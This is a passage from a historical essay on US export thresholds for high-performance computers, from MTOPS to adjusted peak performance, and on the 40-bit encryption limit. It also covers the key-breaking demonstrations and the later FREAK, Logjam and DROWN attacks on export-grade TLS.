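For the upper bound, the researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department uses of high-performance computers. They asked some of the engineers in interviews what the least powerful machine was that would still do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. Engineers found the question odd because they were used to asking for more computing power, and some of their answers were subjective.

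| Project | Rating of the computer used, in MTOPS | Estimated minimum, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for the B-2 bomber | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A design for a later strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Infrared tracking of missiles from ships | 8,980 during development | About 7,400 |
| Modelling of sound in shallow water | Typically 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |

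The first four projects in the table needed only computers that governments could no longer control, as did more than two-thirds of the weapons-development uses with available data. *Building on the Basics* found a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations starting at about 10,000 MTOPS. The second group included detailed weather forecasts, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

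The two traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers, nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, largely no longer applied to computers in this range. American scientists designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was enough for a basic design. Designing more advanced weapons required at least 1,500 MTOPS, but it also required data from nuclear tests, which mattered more than the computer. Codebreaking no longer justified a threshold either, because a country could divide the work among many ordinary machines.

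Opponents of looser controls still saw a nuclear danger. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* warned that Japan would undermine its own security by agreeing to US demands. The changes the US proposed would make it easier to sell supercomputers to China and Russia, which had nuclear weapons, and to India, Israel and Pakistan, which the paper accused of building them in secret. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart agreed that controls could slow such countries, because simulations help improve weapons without live tests. But that argument supports controlling only the machines that governments can keep from these countries, and their study put those above 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

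The minimum computing power an application needs also depends on how long its users can wait. A country with fewer resources might accept spending months longer on an aircraft design, so the minimums for that work are flexible. The minimums for military operations are firmer because, for example, a ship has to track an incoming missile before it arrives. The computer must also fit on the ship, which rules out a room full of slower machines.

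### When the bounds cross

In mid-1995 a threshold between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS met both conditions. A cautious government could choose a number near the bottom of the range and control everything that was controllable. A government could instead choose a number just below 7,000, which would free more computers for export without giving up any known use above the lower bound. The researchers also described giving up a few military uses in return for a large amount of trade, but they did not try to weigh security against sales themselves.

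The range was narrowing because its lower bound was rising. At 7,500 MTOPS, the lower bound would pass the start of the first group of uses, and the government could no longer keep those uses from other countries. The group at 10,000 MTOPS would then set the upper bound. If the lower bound rose steadily between the two forecasts, it would reach that group too in about 1998.

Military needs did not rise to keep the range open. The computing power needed for a problem of a given size tends to fall as programmers improve their methods, the same effect as algorithmic progress in AI. New military uses could appear at the top of the scale only if somebody found problems that needed much more powerful machines and had the money to work on them.

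The controls would fail once the lower bound, the lowest threshold that governments could enforce, passed the minimum computing power needed for every remaining use. Any enforceable threshold would then be too high to protect anything. Choosing a better number could not solve this, and *Building on the Basics* concludes that the government would have to question the controls themselves. The controls could also fail if manufacturers started to build the most powerful computers from parts that anyone could buy, since governments would then have little left to control.

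### The limits of the study and its advice on reviews

The three researchers had only about three months, from late April to late July 1995. Most of their data on military uses came from a Defense Department database that recorded which computers people had or wanted, not the minimum they needed. They interviewed only a small fraction of the project teams. When engineers gave a speed in Mflops without naming the machine, the researchers had to estimate the rating in MTOPS. The upper bound was therefore a rough estimate of where uses began to cluster, and a fuller survey might have changed it.

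CTP was also too crude to distinguish reliably between computers with similar ratings. Better software could make up for a difference of tens of percentage points, so a threshold of 5,000 did not reliably separate a machine rated at 4,800 from one rated at 5,200. The study gave little attention to computers joined by ordinary networks, whose ratings the CTP formula did not add together, although it identified them as a growing problem for the controls.

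Their main practical advice was to review both bounds at least every twelve months, using open methods and reliable data. They said the government usually put off reviews "until a great deal of contentious pressure builds up from industry". The recent record supports this. The Commerce Department promised annual reviews in 1990, but the 195 MTOPS threshold stayed in force for 32 months, and the government proposed a new one only after companies had complained for some time.

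Pressure from companies is also a biased guide to whether a threshold needs changing. Companies have reason to complain when a threshold is so low that it blocks their sales, but not when it is so high that it allows dangerous ones. In a regular review, regulators would look for both errors.

The study's forecasts show why the reviews had to be frequent. If the lower bound rose steadily from 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995 to 7,500 at the end of 1996, it would pass 7,000 after about 16 months. A threshold of 7,000 MTOPS, the highest the researchers could defend, would therefore have lasted half as long as the 195-MTOPS threshold the government had just replaced.

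## Seven increases and a new metric for computer exports, 1996 to 2026

In January 1996, after receiving the Stanford study, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers with different export rules. Exporters needed no licence to sell computers to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. Tier 2 covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, where sales required a licence only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that worried officials more, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales there required a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. Exporters could sell almost no fast computers to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

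The civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS was the highest number the Stanford researchers could defend. The military threshold of 2,000 made less sense, because it was at most half of their lower bound. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, asked officials how they had chosen it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that the officials could neither explain the choice nor produce documents about it.

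The auditors criticised the Stanford study too, finding no empirical evidence in it that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The government had also asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with such computers, but the study described only American military uses. Its lead author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

The new rules reduced the number of computer export licences the government issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Companies now had to determine for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military, though sometimes only the government had the information needed to do so.

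### A thousandfold rise in eight years

The table shows the thresholds for the countries that became tier 3. The first two numbers are the general definition of a supercomputer.

| Date | Threshold, in MTOPS | Months since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 32 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | 23 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers from January 2000 | 42 |
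| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 |

In GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years. The ratio of 190,000 to 195 is 974, which gives a doubling time of

96 months × log 2 / log 974 = 9.7 months

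or about ten months. This average starts from a number that was already out of date in 1993. Counting from June 1991, when the United States and Japan agreed on 195 MTOPS, the threshold doubled about every 13 months.

The increases were also unevenly spaced. The threshold of 7,000 MTOPS lasted 42 months, although the Stanford forecasts implied that it would become unenforceable before the end of 1996. By October 1999, single processors had passed the limit for military buyers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists Motorola's G4 at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130. Officials made up for the delay by raising the threshold five times in 30 months.

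Some senators thought the increases were reckless. At a hearing that March, published as *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, complained that the threshold had risen more than 40-fold in a year, from 2,000 to 85,000. He was comparing the old military limit with the new limit for everyone. The civilian limit rose about sevenfold over the same year, from 12,300 to 85,000.

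### The procedure of 1998

Congress had already tried to make presidents justify such increases. After the 1996 change, companies illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe a similar case in China, where a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a military research institute in 1997. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence.

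Congress responded with a notification procedure in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law in November 1997. Before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to inform the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency. The exporter could go ahead without a licence unless any of these bodies objected in writing within 10 days.

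The president could raise this notice threshold, but first had to send Congress a report that addressed at least three subjects:

1. How far computers between the old and new thresholds were available from other countries.
2. All the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level.
3. The effect of those uses on US national security.

The new notice threshold could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days, which Congress shortened to 60 days in October 2000. The president could raise the licence threshold immediately.

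The two thresholds therefore changed at different times. In August 2000 President Clinton raised both to 28,000 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) wrote the change into the regulations that October. The new notice threshold did not take effect until 26 February 2001, by which time Clinton had raised the licence threshold to 85,000. The next notice threshold, also 85,000, had the shorter waiting period and took effect on 20 March, 22 days later.

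The agencies used the notices to hold up about 4% of the proposed exports, at least for a time. *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Westin, 2001), reports that exporters filed 3,764 complete notices between February 1998 and September 2000. Commerce demanded licence applications for 204 of them, and 165 of those applications did not lead to a licence. Commerce formally denied only 12 and returned the others, some because they were incomplete.

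This check worked only because the notice threshold was lower than the licence threshold. Once both were 85,000, companies could ship any slower computer to civilian buyers in China or Russia without routine government review.

The required report was a weaker check. The new threshold took effect at the end of the waiting period whatever the report contained, unless Congress passed a law blocking the change.

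### What the presidents' reports left out

For the July 1999 increase, officials chose 12,300 MTOPS because they expected a computer with eight Intel processors to reach about that speed in mid-2000. The president's report called such computers widely available and therefore uncontrollable. No law or regulation defined either term, and the auditors could not work out how officials had applied them. The Defense Department predicted that manufacturers would make millions of these systems, but an industry study it used had forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000.

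GAO recommended that Commerce define the two terms. Commerce replied that the terms required judgment and promised only to explore whether defining them would be useful.

The report argued that US security depended on a strong computer industry, but it did not assess what rival militaries might do with the faster computers. The argument has some merit, since the American military relied on that industry. But only 6% of the fast computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 3 countries, so these sales cannot have contributed much to the industry's strength.

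Officials used the same method for the August 2000 increase. They expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001 and set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report mentioned 22 military uses. A 1998 study sponsored by Commerce and Defense had listed 172 uses on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the increase had just freed for civilian buyers.

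The officials responsible already had this study and had chosen to report on three of its ten categories. They told the auditors that their agency lacked the resources to do its own review.

Westin found the same gap in the president's report on the next increase. The report did not mention that computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of the 194 military uses in the 1998 study. Newer information from the Defense Department suggested that the department had between 300 and 500 such uses.

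A threshold may not be too high even if computers below it have many military uses, because buyers may be able to get those computers anyway. But officials were estimating only the lower of the Stanford study's two bounds, and without the upper one they could not tell which uses the controls still protected. Defense officials acknowledged to auditors in 2002 that the market and their view of what they could control, not the military uses, had determined the new threshold.

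In 2006 the Defense Department argued that a complete list was impractical because military uses were too numerous and computing changed too fast. That is probably true, but the Stanford researchers had shown in 1995 that a useful partial list was possible.

### Clusters and the failing metric

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. Export controls rated each machine separately, so a buyer could import many slow computers without a licence and join them together. In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, confirmed the figure in February 2000. The threshold rose that August to 28,000 MTOPS, less than half the rating of the fastest of these clusters.

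A tier 3 buyer therefore needed a licence for one machine of 30,000 MTOPS but not for slower machines that it could join into a much faster cluster. Joining them added only 10 to 30% to their cost. One Indian computing centre advertised its own cluster design although the centre was on the US list of buyers that might help develop weapons of mass destruction.

Clusters could only partly replace large machines. Livermore estimated that they performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. They were also harder to run than to build, because staff had to do much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software would have automated. Livermore's analysts thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems do not divide into parts that separate computers can solve, and clusters are too slow for some battlefield calculations.

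Clustering therefore weakened the controls without making them worthless, and government officials disagreed about how effective they still were. In 2002, two Defense Department offices thought clusters had made all controls on fast computers ineffective, while two of the department's agencies, including its intelligence agency, thought countries of concern still faced serious obstacles.

The MTOPS rating had become a poor guide even to single machines. It depended mostly on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. It did not account for how long the processor waited for data from memory or how fast the computer's parts exchanged information. In December 1997, experts from government, industry and academia met and found that a system's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, which is more than the August 2000 increase in the threshold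 from 20,000 to 28,000. They still considered the rating usable for a single computing element, but wanted officials to re-evaluate any such measure every two years. By 2000, officials and companies were telling GAO that the metric was no longer valid.

This was metric drift, and raising the number could not fix it. The auditors collected 12 alternatives, two of which would have made the threshold adjust automatically:

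- **Rank.** Exporters would need a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. This is a relative threshold, so it would rise whenever the list did.
- **Sales.** Every six months, officials would identify the processors in mass production and set the threshold at a multiple of the speed of one of them. This is a form of indexation.

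One official objected that sales figures were unrelated to national security, and some companies doubted that the government could keep up with the market. Neither idea dealt with clusters of computers.

GAO recommended that a panel of experts compare the alternatives. The Energy Department agreed. Commerce and Defense accepted most of the findings but rejected the panel, saying that the government was already studying the matter. Neither department supplied evidence of these studies when GAO asked for it.

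### The missing 190,000 MTOPS machines

In August 2001 a coalition of American computer companies wrote to the government asking for another increase. In his report to Congress that December, President George W. Bush predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. Such a server would reach nearly 190,000 MTOPS, and 190,000 became the new threshold.

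The auditors contacted all ten manufacturers named in the report. By May 2002 only Unisys was making the machine. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was too little software and demand for such powerful servers.

Export regulations already provided for checking such claims through a foreign availability assessment, in which officials determine whether buyers can get items of comparable quality elsewhere in quantities that would make the control ineffective. The law did not require an assessment here, and Commerce did not carry one out. Its officials said the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. By contrast, Commerce had rejected claims of foreign availability from makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, even when they showed that competitors were already selling to controlled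 countries.

Little trade was at stake. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China.

The three departments answered the auditors differently:

- **Commerce** insisted that its review had been thorough and cited regular meetings with an industry advisory panel. It conceded that the market for the servers might have grown more slowly than expected, but argued that mass-produced processors and clustering equipment already gave buyers the same computing power.
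- **State** agreed that the analysis had gaps but said that governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. Weapons designers could use slower machines and wait a little longer, and America's own nuclear weapons laboratories were moving to clusters.
- **Defense** did not address the findings. It said it was reviewing computer controls and possible new metrics. Its officials had told the auditors that the study had no deadline and no formal terms of reference.

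State made the better argument for raising the threshold, but the president's report had not relied on it, and a Defense Department study of October 2001 had rejected it. The argument also went further than State needed, because if governments could not control fast computers at all, 190,000 was no easier to justify than any other number.

### Wassenaar and a metric written into law

Other countries also influenced these numbers. CoCom, the Cold War committee on export controls, ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members (33 countries in 2002) agree by consensus on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides which exports to license.

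The United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS while the Wassenaar list remained at 28,000. American companies could then sell computers without a licence when some of their foreign competitors needed one for the same machines. Other Wassenaar members complained, and State Department officials feared that agreement on other goods would be harder to reach. Commerce replied that the United States had only widened an exemption and had not changed the formal control level, but GAO answered that the effect was the same.

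The complaints were about how the United States had acted. Most members wanted looser controls. In 1998, 31 of them supported freeing all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, and only the United States and Britain objected. By 2001 a majority wanted to remove computers from the list. That December the European Union proposed abolishing the MTOPS threshold. The United States refused, partly because a 1998 U.S. law required officials to use MTOPS, and proposed a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS instead, which Wassenaar later adopted.

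Congress had written the metric into a statute, so officials could change the threshold but not the unit it was measured in. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

### Adjusted peak performance

In 2002, the State Department told the auditors that Wassenaar members would never accept a measure called "adjusted Gflops". Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004, and the panel agreed on a similar measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). Wassenaar adopted APP in December 2005. President Bush reported the change to Congress in February 2006, and the Federal Register published the new rule that April.

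The formula is

APP = sum of (W × R) over all the processors

Here R is the highest rate at which a processor can add or multiply decimal numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and manufacturers mostly built them into specialised supercomputers. The result is in weighted teraflops, or WT.

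The first threshold was 0.75 WT. A machine built from ordinary processors reaches it at 2.5 trillion FLOP/s, because 2.5 × 0.3 is 0.75, and a vector machine reaches it at about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s. APP is simpler than the old formula and excludes the 32-bit arithmetic that had inflated some CTP scores. But it still measures peak speed and, apart from the higher weight for vector machines, does not account for memory or the links between processors.

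The new metric also loosened the controls. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), Commerce had licensed 29 computers, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 increase. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would need no licence.

The auditors could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75. A working group had collected plenty of data but kept no record of how it had compared the possible thresholds. The group had relied partly on the Top500 list, whose data come from the people who enter their machines. Commerce defended the list, pointing out that its organisers make random checks and that a manufacturer caught exaggerating would lose credibility. Defense said the list was consistent with its own test data but did not say how many machines it had checked.

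The Defense Department added that computers last only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine too old for the US government could still be useful to a foreign military.

Later Wassenaar revisions raised the APP threshold in steps to 70 WT by the early 2020s, 93 times its first value. That is a doubling every two to three years, compared with every ten months in the MTOPS era. Since 2023, US officials have used a different measure, total processing performance, for AI chips.

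Presidents could change the number quickly because they only had to announce it, and two of the increases came five months apart. Replacing the metric took more than five years after officials and companies had agreed that it was invalid, because the change required a new formula and the consent of every Wassenaar member. The text of the 1998 act still uses the old metric, starting from a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. In 2017 President Donald Trump delegated responsibility for the act's reports to Congress to the Secretary of Commerce.

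## Export limits on encryption key length, 1992 to 2000, and the damage they left

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. From 1992, American companies could easily export mass-market software with encryption if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Officials raised the thresholds for computers because ordinary products had outgrown them, but the 40-bit limit held the encryption in exported products at a fixed strength while the computers that could break it got faster.

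### Searching for a key

The simplest way to break a cipher is a brute-force search, trying one key after another until the message becomes readable. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to opening a safe by dialling every combination. The search always succeeds eventually, so a key protects a message only if finding it takes too long to be worthwhile.

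A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and a searcher on average finds the right one halfway through. A machine that tests s keys per second therefore needs an average of

2^(n − 1) / s seconds

The table is based on testing 88 billion keys per second, the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built in 1998.

| Key length, in bits | Possible keys | Average search | Longest search |
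|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 56 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.7 days | 9.5 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The average search for a 128-bit key would take more than four billion times the age of the universe.

Searches also get cheaper as computing does. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, so a key effectively loses one bit of strength in that time. At that rate, a 56-bit key would cost as little to find in 24 years as a 40-bit key does today. A 128-bit key would take 108 years to become as weak as a 56-bit key is now.

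Encrypting a message with a 128-bit key typically takes hardly more computing than with a 40-bit key, so companies had no technical reason to sell products with short keys.

These figures apply to symmetric ciphers, in which the sender and the receiver share one secret key. Public-key ciphers let two strangers agree on such a key over an open network. The best-known one, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Mathematicians know much faster ways to do this than trying every possibility, so RSA keys have to be far longer than symmetric keys, and even a 512-bit RSA key is weak.

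### The 40-bit allowance of 1992

For most of the Cold War, nearly all customers for encryption were armed forces, and the State Department controlled its export as a munition. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products. In 1992 their trade group, the Software Publishers Association, reached a deal with the government that let mass-market software move to the Commerce Department's much looser controls if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys.

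The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the other conditions. Products could not let users alter the encryption, and a public key used to exchange the 40-bit key could have at most 512 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the company's encrypted output with the correct result. Officials set out these conditions in a department newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so they could change them without asking for public comment.

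The 1996 study found no analysis that supported the 40-bit figure and said it was probably a political compromise. Many outside observers believed instead that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, would allow the export only of encryption it could easily break. The study pointed out that anyone who reasons this way must reject any limit the government would accept.

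Some buyers could get stronger products. Software made only for banking transactions could use keys of any length, because officials wanted to protect the financial system. The State Department usually let American companies export stronger encryption for their own use abroad, but it had not written this practice into the rules.

The limit affected Americans too. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with strong encryption for the United States and a 40-bit version for everyone else. The strong version was hard enough to get that most Americans used the 40-bit one.

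### The arguments over a ceiling

According to the National Research Council, the government had two main reasons for the controls. It wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption, because intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign messages. It also wanted to see and influence what companies were developing, and companies had to show officials their products to get a licence. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to many messages whatever the government did, so the controls were meant to buy time.

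FBI director Louis Freeh told a House committee in June 1997 that his agency had no way to break strong encryption quickly enough to help in a kidnapping.

Critics replied that foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and hundreds of thousands of people knew how to download encryption software from the Internet. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of intercepted messages was still unencrypted. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales.

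The committee thought both sides were partly right. The controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but the major powers did not need American ciphers because they made their own. The committee also noted that few Americans used encryption either, so its rarity abroad did not prove the controls worked.

Its main recommendation was to free exports of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in the 1970s, and then to raise the limit periodically as technology improved. Companies would have to give the government full technical details of each product in confidence. The committee expected DES to be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only the most determined and best-funded organisations could search for its keys.

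Blaze and colleagues had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier. The seven included some of the world's best-known cryptographers, and the Business Software Alliance, another trade group that opposed the limits, had paid for their one-day meeting. They estimated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a key by searching. A hacker with a $400 programmable chip could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. A company that spent $300,000 could find a 56-bit key in 19 days with chips already on the market, or in three hours with custom chips. An intelligence agency with $300 million could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds.

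"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" concluded that a key needed at least 75 bits to resist the best-funded attackers in 1996. Because companies keep using a cipher for years and some secrets must last for decades, it added 14 bits for 20 years of progress in computing, rounded up, and recommended a minimum of 90 bits. This method gives both a minimum key length and a date until which it should be adequate. By the same arithmetic, DES was about as strong in 1975 as a 70-bit cipher was in 1995.

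### The key-breaking demonstrations

Researchers and hobbyists tested these estimates in public. In most of these tests, someone published an encrypted message as a challenge and others raced to find the key.

| Date | Key length, in bits | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
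| January 1997 | 40 | About 250 workstations in Berkeley, California | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 | About 78,000 computers on the Internet | 96 days |
| Early 1998 | 56 | About 50,000 processors on the Internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 | EFF's purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers | 22 hours 15 minutes |

In 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a customer's order form (with an invented name and address) that Netscape's browser had sent in its secure mode. A student repeated the feat in January 1996 using only one computer.

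Search times also depend on luck. The volunteers of early 1998 had to try about 85% of the keys, according to *Brute Force Attacks on DES*, while EFF's machine found its key after trying about a quarter of them. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives the machine's average search time as 4.5 days.

Government officials used the slow search of June 1997 as evidence that DES was strong. EFF's *Overview* reprints the testimony of William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, at the same hearing as Freeh. Crowell said that the search had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that a 64-bit key would have taken them 7,000 years. The correct figure is about 67 years, because eight extra bits make a search 256 times longer. His figure for 128-bit keys was also about a hundred times too high, but either figure is far beyond any practical search.

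EFF made a more basic objection, that ordinary computers are a poor tool for testing keys because DES runs slowly in software and quickly in chips that do nothing else. To prove this, it built a machine of 1,536 custom chips controlled by one personal computer. Rambus' *DES Key Search* reports that the chips held more than 37,000 search units, each testing keys independently. The project took less than a year and cost EFF less than $250,000. EFF published the design only in a printed book, because publishing it on the Internet might have been a crime under the export controls.

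EFF's DES-cracking machine was about 36 times slower than the $300,000 machine Blaze and colleagues had described, but most of EFF's money went on research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less. The National Research Council's forecast was less accurate, since its committee had expected DES to last a decade and EFF, a small non-profit, broke it after two years.

Part of Freeh's argument still held. The machine showed that DES was weak, but no machine could try every 128-bit key, so better equipment would not help the police once criminals used long keys. EFF replied that investigators usually get the text another way, such as by asking the suspect for the key or finding another copy on the disk. It cited a study of organised crime and terrorism that had found no case in which a suspect went free because files were encrypted.

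### From 56 bits to no limit

The government made its first large concession before most of these demonstrations. In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department's control. New rules let companies export 56-bit products until 1 January 1999 if they promised to build in key recovery, a way for the government to obtain the key to a message. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. Dozens of companies signed up, but EFF doubted that many would keep the promise, because customers did not want products that someone else could unlock.

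In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke DES, the administration announced it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. The new rule took effect at the end of December. Less than three weeks later, EFF and its volunteers found a 56-bit key in under a day.

In December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also changed their common list, freeing products with symmetric keys of up to 56 bits and setting a 64-bit limit for mass-market products. This tightened the rules for some countries, because the list had previously exempted mass-market software whatever its key length. EFF's machine would have needed an average of 3.3 years to find a 64-bit key, but a hundred of them could have done it in about 12 days. The members dropped the 64-bit limit in 2000.

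In January 2000 the United States removed nearly all the limits on key length. After a one-time government review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in all but a few embargoed countries. They could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. Programmers could publish encryption source code on the Internet if they notified the Commerce Department.

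By then, the 40-bit limit had applied for more than seven years, including a little over six before 56-bit exports were allowed unconditionally. Under the 18-month rule, the cost of breaking a 40-bit key fell about 16-fold in those six years.

Companies kept their products at 40 bits to export them, so the 40-bit limit did not suffer from number drift as the computer thresholds did. Those products became less secure every year, and much of the harm fell on customers who had probably never heard of the limit.

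The incentives to revise the limit were also different. As key searches became easier, American intelligence agencies could more easily read data encrypted with exported products, so they had little reason to ask for a higher limit. The searches also became easier for criminals and foreign governments. Software companies did press for change, as computer makers had, but raising the limit could not strengthen products that customers had already installed.

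### Export-grade encryption in later software

A browser and a website open a secure (HTTPS) connection by agreeing on which ciphers to use, following a protocol first called SSL and later TLS. Because of the export limits, the protocol's designers included deliberately weak "export-grade" options so that American servers could connect to foreign browsers. The 2006 version, TLS 1.1, prohibited these options, but many programs kept them so that they could still connect to old software.

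Most experts thought this was harmless. Modern browsers did not ask for export-grade encryption, and *Attack of the week* (2015) says people believed that almost no servers still offered it. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks that showed it was not harmless.

| Attack | Export-grade option | Share of HTTPS servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | More than 25% of all servers |
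| Logjam, 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman keys | 8.4% of those among the million most popular domains |
| DROWN, 2016 | 40-bit symmetric keys | 33% of all servers |

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe FREAK. An attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance by controlling a wireless network, and proceeds as follows:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
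2. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
3. The browser should reject this key, because it never asked for one, but a bug makes it accept.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then read and alter everything the two sides send.

Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. By 2015, factoring one took a few hours on rented computers, and many servers reused the same key for days, so an attacker could factor it in advance. The FREAK bug affected most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop ones. Websites with a trusted certificate, which browsers accept as proof of a site's identity, were more likely to be vulnerable. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of these sites were vulnerable.

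Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a browser bug. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, which relies on a large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that two 512-bit primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable sites. After about a week of computing on each prime, they could break any connection using that prime in about a minute. The paper gives the vulnerable share of all servers with trusted certificates as 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another.

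Developers added the more common of the two primes to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the United States dropped the limit that had made such a short prime necessary. About 564,000 servers with trusted certificates still used that prime in 2015.

The DROWN attack (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) could decrypt connections that used modern encryption if the server still accepted SSLv2, an encryption protocol from the mid-1990s. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, then sends the server altered copies of their encrypted keys over SSLv2. In export-grade mode, only 40 bits of the SSLv2 key are secret, so the attacker can try every possibility and use the server's reply to check each guess. After about 40,000 such probes, the attacker can decrypt one of the recorded connections. The researchers did this in under eight hours on rented computers,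 for $440.

17% of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable because many others used the same RSA key as a server that did, such as a company's mail server. Among servers with trusted certificates, 22% were vulnerable.

Each of the three main attacks worked because somebody had once shortened a key to satisfy the export rules, but the rules were not the only cause. FREAK also depended on careless programming, and DROWN depended on administrators leaving a protocol running that experts had considered broken for 20 years. A form of DROWN that needed less computation relied on separate bugs in OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. The percentages count all servers that were open to attack, whether or not anyone attacked them. The researchers who found DROWN knew of no earlier use of it.

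Software makers responded quickly. Browser makers began to reject short Diffie-Hellman keys, and OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to set up a server vulnerable to DROWN. By 2019 about 1.2% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable to that attack.

### The key lengths still on the lists

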